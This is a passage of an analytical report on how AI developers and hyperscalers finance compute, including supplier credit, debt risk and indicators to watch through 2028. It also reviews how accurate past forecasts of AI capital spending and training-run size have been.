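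Suppliers in many industries lend to their customers, and the arrangement is sound if the customer's business grows. But Broadcom's sales, its loan and its shares all depend on Anthropic. If Anthropic got into difficulty, all three would lose value together, and Broadcom would still have to repay its own lenders.

Chips bought on credit add as much training compute as any others, but orders for them are weaker evidence of demand than orders paid for with customers' money. Suppliers' credit could also shrink when a developer most needs it. Google, for instance, can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic conditional on revenue targets.

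A large part of Anthropic's funding is circular, but not most of it. According to figures in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the seven suppliers provided 22% of what it raised in November, and the rest came from the public offering. Anthropic's revenue also exceeds its compute costs. OpenAI's revenue falls short of its own compute costs, and it relies more on investors, including Nvidia.

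### What happens if demand disappoints

A fall in demand would hurt developers first, because they buy compute years ahead and sell it by the month. Kahn reports that Anthropic's customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services at the end of June 2026, less than the company earned in that quarter. Its own commitments total about $900 billion. A developer's shareholders would lose money first, followed by its suppliers if it could not pay them.

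Among the suppliers, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could absorb large losses because they have other businesses, but specialised companies that borrowed to build for one or two customers could not. By November 2025, OpenAI's partners had taken on or were negotiating about $96 billion of debt, including $30 billion borrowed by SoftBank, Oracle and CoreWeave. CoreWeave then had $14 billion of debt and $39 billion of future leases, against expected revenue of $5 billion for the year. Insuring its debt against default cost about 6.4% of the amount insured each year, compared with about 1% for Oracle.

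Even the strongest companies share some of the risk with outside investors. Meta is providing 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas and will rent the finished buildings. Outside investors are supplying the remaining amount, about $33 billion, and could lose much of it if Meta eventually left and no other tenant wanted the space.

If demand fell, a hyperscaler could almost immediately cut its budget for chips it had not yet ordered, and a developer could let short-term rentals end within months. But chips already on order would keep arriving for perhaps another year or more, and minimum payments to cloud companies continue into the 2030s. If the fall came in early 2028, new orders could drop that spring, but total capacity would probably keep growing into 2029. The effect on the largest training run might not be visible until 2029 or 2030.

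Nesov expects compute to be cheap to rent in a slump because existing data centres would remain. Rents could fall as far as running costs, since an owner with an installed chip and no better customer gains from any price that covers electricity, staff and repairs, even if the rent never repays the purchase price. A GB200 chip and its share of the site's equipment draw about 2.5 kilowatts. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs 20 cents an hour, compared with the roughly $3.30 an hour that multi-year contracts charged in 2025.

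A 3.5-month training run on a million GB200s would do about 2e28 FLOP, the size Nesov now expects for the largest run of 2028. It would cost $8.4 billion at $3.30 per chip-hour, or $4.2 billion at half that price. To get the lower price, a developer would need to find enough idle chips at one site or at well-connected sites, and bankruptcy proceedings could make those chips unavailable. The opportunity would also be temporary, because after a few years without much new investment the available chips would be old and inefficient.

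### Figures to watch through 2028

The thresholds below for developers' revenue come from the middle assumptions in the worked example and from OpenAI's projection. The others are judgements.

| Figure | Latest | Favours continued growth | Favours a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annualised revenue of the leading developer, late 2028 | $68 billion | Above $200 billion | Below $110 billion |
| OpenAI's revenue for 2027 | About $36 billion expected for 2026 | $64 billion or more | $50 billion or less |
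| Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute | $1.70 | Above $2 | Falling towards $1 |
| Four hyperscalers' free cash flow over 12 months | $62 billion | Recovers while capital expenditure passes $1 trillion a year | Stays negative, and companies cut their budgets |
| Hyperscalers' AI-related bonds per year | Over $305 billion | Rises without much higher interest | Falls, or rises only at much higher interest |

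If Anthropic's revenue grew 1.74-fold a year from its current rate, it would reach the $200 billion threshold in late 2028 and about $620 billion in late 2030. Revenue below $110 billion would not quite cover a $140 billion system. Revenue between $110 billion and $200 billion could still support Epoch AI's projected $200 billion system, which needs about $160 billion a year.

Rising debt is the hardest figure to interpret. It lets companies build more than their earnings would permit for a year or two, which supports higher forecasts for 2027 and 2028. But it also leaves them with interest to pay, and makes the systems of 2029 and 2030 depend on lenders as well as customers. Continued growth is more likely if revenue is rising along with debt. If companies are borrowing more because free cash flow is falling, that is a sign they are nearing the limit of what they can finance.

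Better revenue figures should be available soon. Anthropic now has to report its results as a public company. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, which would require it to publish audited accounts in place of the annualised figures reported in the press.

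## How earlier forecasts have fared

Past forecasts provide a rough test of the claim that nobody can yet know how much companies will invest beyond their existing contracts. Financial analysts have underestimated spending every year since 2024, while several forecasts of the size of the largest training run have been too high, one by a factor of hundreds.

### Companies' guidance for 2026

The hyperscalers' own guidance has been fairly accurate within the year. Fitzgerald tracked how it changed during 2026:

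| Month | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | $200 billion | $175–185 billion | $115–135 billion | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $640 billion or more |
| July | $220 billion | $195–205 billion | $130–145 billion | $175 billion | $720–745 billion |
| October | $220 billion | $195–205 billion | $135–145 billion | $170 billion | $720–740 billion |

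The midpoint of the October total is 14% above the January figure. Microsoft accounts for about a third of the increase, and its January figure is an estimate rather than guidance. The other three companies' midpoints rose by 11%. The total has barely changed since July. OpenAI's longer-range plan changed much more, rising by 43% in five months.

The year could still end outside the October range. To meet their guidance, Alphabet would have to spend $63–73 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $51 billion in the third, and Meta $49–59 billion, up from $35 billion.

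Higher prices explain part of the increase since January. According to Circlo, Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its extra spending to more expensive components, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said memory prices were the main reason for Meta's higher guidance.

### Analysts' forecasts of spending

Wall Street analysts have forecast capital expenditure much less accurately than the companies themselves. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reports that at the start of both 2024 and 2025, the average of analysts' estimates implied that hyperscalers' capital expenditure would grow by about 20% that year. It grew by more than 50% both times. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives totals of $154 billion for 2023, $241 billion for 2024 and $416 billion for 2025, increases of 56% and then 73%.

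Analysts' early estimates for 2026 were even less accurate. Barton, of the investment firm Coatue, wrote in *Underestimating the AI Capex Cycle* that the consensus for 2026 had reached about $518 billion, 65% more than at the start of 2025, which implies an initial estimate of about $314 billion. Finviz's *AI Overdrive* reports that the consensus then rose by $127 billion during one round of company results in early 2026, to $667 billion. Vanguard now estimates $777 billion for the year.

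Each figure in the table is the outcome divided by the forecast, so 1.4 means companies spent 40% more than forecast. The figures for 2026 use the latest estimates because the year has not ended.

| Forecast made | Forecast | Horizon | Outcome | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | Analysts: 20% growth in 2024 | 1 year | 56% growth | 1.3 |
| Start of 2025 | Analysts: 20% growth in 2025 | 1 year | 73% growth | 1.4 |
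| Start of 2025 | Analysts: $314 billion in 2026 | 2 years | $777 billion | 2.5 |
| January 2026 | Analysts: $540 billion in 2026 | 1 year | $777 billion | 1.4 |
| Early 2026, after company results | Analysts: $667 billion in 2026 | 10–11 months | $777 billion | 1.2 |
| January 2026 | Four companies' guidance: $640 billion | 11 months | $720–740 billion | 1.1 |
| July 2026 | Four companies' guidance: $720–745 billion | 5 months | $720–740 billion | 1.0 |

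Analysts kept expecting growth to slow down. In August 2025, they expected Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta to spend $350 billion that year and $402 billion in 2026, according to Morningstar's *A 400 billion bonanza* (2025). Analysts at Roth called the 2026 figure conservative at the time, because it implied that spending would rise by about $50 billion after rising by $115 billion in 2025. The October guidance for 2026 is 82% above that figure. In December 2025, analysts expected year-on-year growth to fall from 75% to 25% by the end of 2026, but in the third quarter of 2026 it was 84% for the four largest companies.

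Simply assuming that spending would grow as fast as it had the year before would have given better forecasts for 2025 and 2026, about 9% and 8% too low. But the same method would have been 25% too high for 2023, when spending fell slightly, and 38% too low for 2024, when the boom began. It worked only while growth was steady, and forecasters disagree about a change in growth for 2028 and later.

Some upward revision of spending estimates is normal. *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates* (Barron's, 2026) compared analysts' first and later estimates for Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle for each financial year. Over the past decade, estimates rose by an average of 33%. Estimates for the 2027 financial year had already risen by 183% by August 2026, with Alphabet's going from $82 billion to $301 billion.

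Analysts' current consensus is that the companies will spend about $1.1 trillion in 2027. If that forecast is as far below the outcome as the one-year forecasts in the table, they will spend $1.4–1.6 trillion. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports a TrendForce projection that a wider group of nine cloud providers, including four from China, could spend more than $1.5 trillion. TrendForce expects part of that rise to come from more expensive equipment. Raising forecasts to correct for analysts' past errors makes sense only while the boom continues, because it would make the forecast worse in the year that spending fell.

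The consensus forecast is almost flat after 2027, at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year through 2030. This is weak evidence for the forecasters who expect budgets to stop rising, because analysts' forecasts have been too low in each of the past three years.

### Right about the money, too high on the run

Romeo Dean's forecast for AI 2027, from April 2025, covers both spending and training runs, so it shows where the errors arise. Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million. He expected the leading AI company to spend $16 billion on compute in 2025, and OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion. For 2026, he expected the leading company to earn $45 billion. Anthropic earned $33 billion in the first nine months and will pass $50 billion if its fourth quarter matches its third.

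Dean's forecast of total investment was probably too low. He expected $600 billion of spending on AI data centres worldwide in 2026. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) gives a much higher figure, though the two figures may not cover the same spending.

By contrast, Dean's forecast for the size of training runs was too high. He expected a 4e27 FLOP run to finish by February 2026, about three times Nesov's estimate for the largest models of that year. Dean assumed the leading company would use 40% of its compute on the run, or about 650,000 H100-equivalents, for seven or eight months. Nesov assumed 200,000 H100s for three months, with faster 8-bit arithmetic making up part of the difference. Dean's figure also includes post-training. If post-training took as much compute as pre-training in 2026, his forecast was too high by a factor of only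 1.5.

### Forecasts of run size since 2018

The best-known early trend comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. OpenAI warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, but argued that nobody should be confident it would stop soon. Greg Brockman of OpenAI went further and told a congressional committee that the company expected the growth to continue for five more years.

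The trend of tenfold annual growth was already ending. In *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) put the training compute of one of the largest models of 2020 at 600,000 times the 2012 level. That was only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero had used more than two years earlier. If compute had kept growing tenfold a year, AlphaGo Zero's 1.6e23 FLOP would have become 1.6e28 by late 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained that year, took about 2e25 FLOP, or 800 times less.

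The error arose partly because OpenAI's data ended with outliers. AlphaGo Master, from January 2017, used about 22 times as much compute as any model before it, which made the recent trend look steeper. Low starting costs also made rapid growth possible for a while. OpenAI believed the largest runs of 2018 used hardware worth less than $10 million, so companies could multiply their budgets many times before they were spending large sums.

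Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated how long the growth in compute for the largest AI experiments could last. If compute grew tenfold a year while chips slowly became cheaper, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. It would go from about $10 million to $20 billion, which Carey took as the limit for a private company, within about 3.5 to 4.5 years. Government money and much cheaper specialised chips could extend the trend to ten years at most. Carey presented these as upper limits, and the trend ended well short of them.

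The calculation's budget assumptions have held up less well. Carey assumed that the US government might spend up to $200 billion, or 1% of the country's economic output, on a single AI experiment. Amazon alone expects capital expenditure of $220 billion in 2026. That money will pay for far more than one experiment, but the comparison is a reason to be cautious about any fixed limit on company spending, including Nesov's view that nobody would pay $770 billion for a training system in 2030 without a breakthrough in AI.

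Lohn and Musser made a similar argument from chip supply in *AI and Compute*. They calculated that if the 2018 trend continued, training a single model at the end of 2025 would take every GPU in every data centre for three years. They were right that this could not happen. The largest known training run of 2025, for Grok 4, used about 100,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 1% of the world's supply.

CSET also expected growth in computing to slow and researchers to turn towards more efficient methods and more specialised applications. This prediction has held up less well. Methods became more efficient, but developers kept training much larger general-purpose models. Forecasters can show that tenfold growth must end without knowing whether the next rate will be fourfold or 1.4-fold.

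In 2022, Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* reported a slower trend over a longer period. Training compute had doubled every six months since the start of deep learning, or grown fourfold a year. Applied to GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP in 2020, that rate gives 1.2e27 FLOP for 2026, almost exactly Nesov's estimate of 1.3e27. The match was partly luck. When researchers fitted a trend to only the largest models in the same data, they got a doubling time of 10.7 months, or 2.2-fold growth a year. That rate gives about 3e25 FLOP for 2026, roughly one-fortieth of Nesov's estimate.

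Another forecast of a slowdown, in a 2024 online post, was based on electricity supply. It gave a 33% chance that growth in the number of chips per training run would slow sharply after GPT-5. The writer expected GPT-5 to need about 250 megawatts, when the largest data centre seemed to draw 150. Another tenfold increase would require 2.5 gigawatts and perhaps four years of construction, which would limit growth in chip numbers to about 1.8-fold a year. The writer later marked the claim as probably wrong, after readers argued that developers could spread a run over several sites.

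This forecast never had a fair test, because GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Power has been less of an obstacle than the writer feared, and three sites had reached a gigawatt by November 2026. The four-year estimate for 2.5 gigawatts still looks reasonable, since OpenAI's Shackelford County site is due to have about 2 gigawatts in late 2028. But compute can grow quickly even when chip numbers grow slowly. Nesov's estimate for 2026 assumes eight times as many chips as GPT-4 used but 65 times the compute, mainly because each chip is much faster.

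| Forecast made | Forecast | Horizon | Outcome | Size of miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Tenfold growth a year, giving 1.6e28 FLOP by late 2022 | 4.5 years | 2e25 FLOP | 800 times too high |
| January 2022 | Tenfold growth cannot last | 4 years | About fourfold growth | None |
| 2022 | Fourfold growth a year, giving 1.2e27 FLOP in 2026 | 4 years | 1.3e27 FLOP | About 10% too low |
| 2022 | 2.2-fold growth a year, giving 3e25 FLOP in 2026 | 4 years | 1.3e27 FLOP | 40 times too low |
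| 2024 | 33% chance of a slowdown after GPT-5 | 1–2 years | GPT-5 smaller than assumed | Unclear |
| April 2025 | 4e27 FLOP by February 2026 | 10 months | 1.3e27 FLOP | 3 times too high |

The 2026 outcomes are themselves estimates by outsiders, so the 10% miss is much smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate it is measured against. The larger misses would remain even if Nesov's estimate were wrong by a factor of two.

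### Why Nesov's own estimates fell

Nesov's forecasts fell between 2025 and 2026, mostly because the later figures describe a different quantity. *Slowdown After 2028* gave 4e27 FLOP for 2026 and 5e28 for 2028, which is what the leading training system of each year could do if one run used all of it. The figures he gave a year later, 1.3e27 and 2e28, are what a developer probably used, or will use, for a model released in that year. Such a model has to train on hardware that was ready some months earlier.

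Nesov also assumed 16-bit arithmetic in 2025 and 8-bit in 2026. The table converts the 2025 figures to 8-bit and compares them with the 2026 estimates for models released a year after each system.

| Training system | 2025 estimate, 16-bit | 2025 estimate, converted to 8-bit | 2026 estimate for the next year's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading system of 2026 | 4e27 FLOP | 8e27 FLOP | 6e27 FLOP |
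| Leading system of 2028 | 5e28 FLOP | 1e29 FLOP | 8e28 FLOP |

On this basis, the estimates fell by only 20 to 25%, and more than half of that fall comes from assuming 3 months of training instead of 3.5. Nesov's view of the hardware has therefore hardly changed. The 2025 figure is still three times too high if read as a forecast for the largest model released in 2026. The figures for 2028 and 2029 remain forecasts and depend on Nesov's assumption about how much of its capacity a developer gives to one run.

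### Older evidence on investment plans

Economists were studying whether firms carry out their investment plans long before AI data centres existed. *Investment Plans and Stock Returns* (Lamont, 2000) used a US government survey of firms' planned capital expenditure. Plans at the beginning of the year explained more than three-quarters of the variation in the growth of total investment between 1948 and 1993. If plans explain exactly three-quarters, a forecaster who uses them makes errors about half as large as one who predicts average growth every year.

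Lamont also found that plans rose when share prices rose, while actual investment did not, probably because firms take time to carry out their decisions. If AI companies behave the same way, a fall in share prices would affect their plans for the following year before it affected their spending. In a 1999 version of the paper, Lamont reported that firms tended to invest more than planned when profits were high. The upward revisions of 2026, which came as cloud revenue was growing quickly, fit that pattern.

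These results support the use of guidance for the year ahead, but they apply only partly to AI. The survey covered firms across the whole economy, so individual firms' departures from their plans partly cancelled out. Four hyperscalers serving many of the same customers are more likely to miss their plans in the same direction. The three-quarters figure also measures how well plans track changes in investment. It could be just as high if firms always spent 10% more than they planned, and a forecaster would still need to correct for that bias. Finally, a survey of one-year plans cannot show whether companies will carry out their plans for 2029.

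### How errors grow with the horizon

The clearest pattern is in spending forecasts, which were too low by more the further ahead they were made. Companies' guidance was nearly exact five months before the end of the year and 12% below the latest figure eleven months before. Spending was 1.3 to 1.4 times what analysts had estimated a year ahead, and 2.5 times what they had estimated two years ahead. If errors kept compounding at that pace, a forecast three years ahead would be wrong by a factor of about three or four. But all these errors come from one boom and probably have the same cause, so they are much weaker evidence than seven separate tests would be.

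Longer-range forecasts of run size have not always been less accurate. Fourfold growth was a good guide over four years, while Dean's forecast was off by a factor of three after ten months because it overestimated how many chips one run would use and for how long. Forecasts of particular hardware have been more accurate. Nesov's 2025 estimate of Abilene's peak speed was within about 8% of Epoch AI's current figure, although the site opened late.

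In forecasts several years ahead, the assumed growth rate matters most because errors in it compound. If compute grows 1.5 times faster or slower each year than expected, the forecast is wrong by a factor of 1.5 after one year and a factor of five after four years. Since the error could go either way, a forecast for 2030 made at the end of 2026 would then have a 25-fold range.

Some forecasts several years ahead have been accurate, so the record does not show that later investment is unknowable, but nobody could have been sure in advance which forecasts to trust. In 2022, researchers could get either fourfold or 2.2-fold annual growth from the same data, depending on which models they included, and the two rates led to projections for 2026 that differed by a factor of almost 40.
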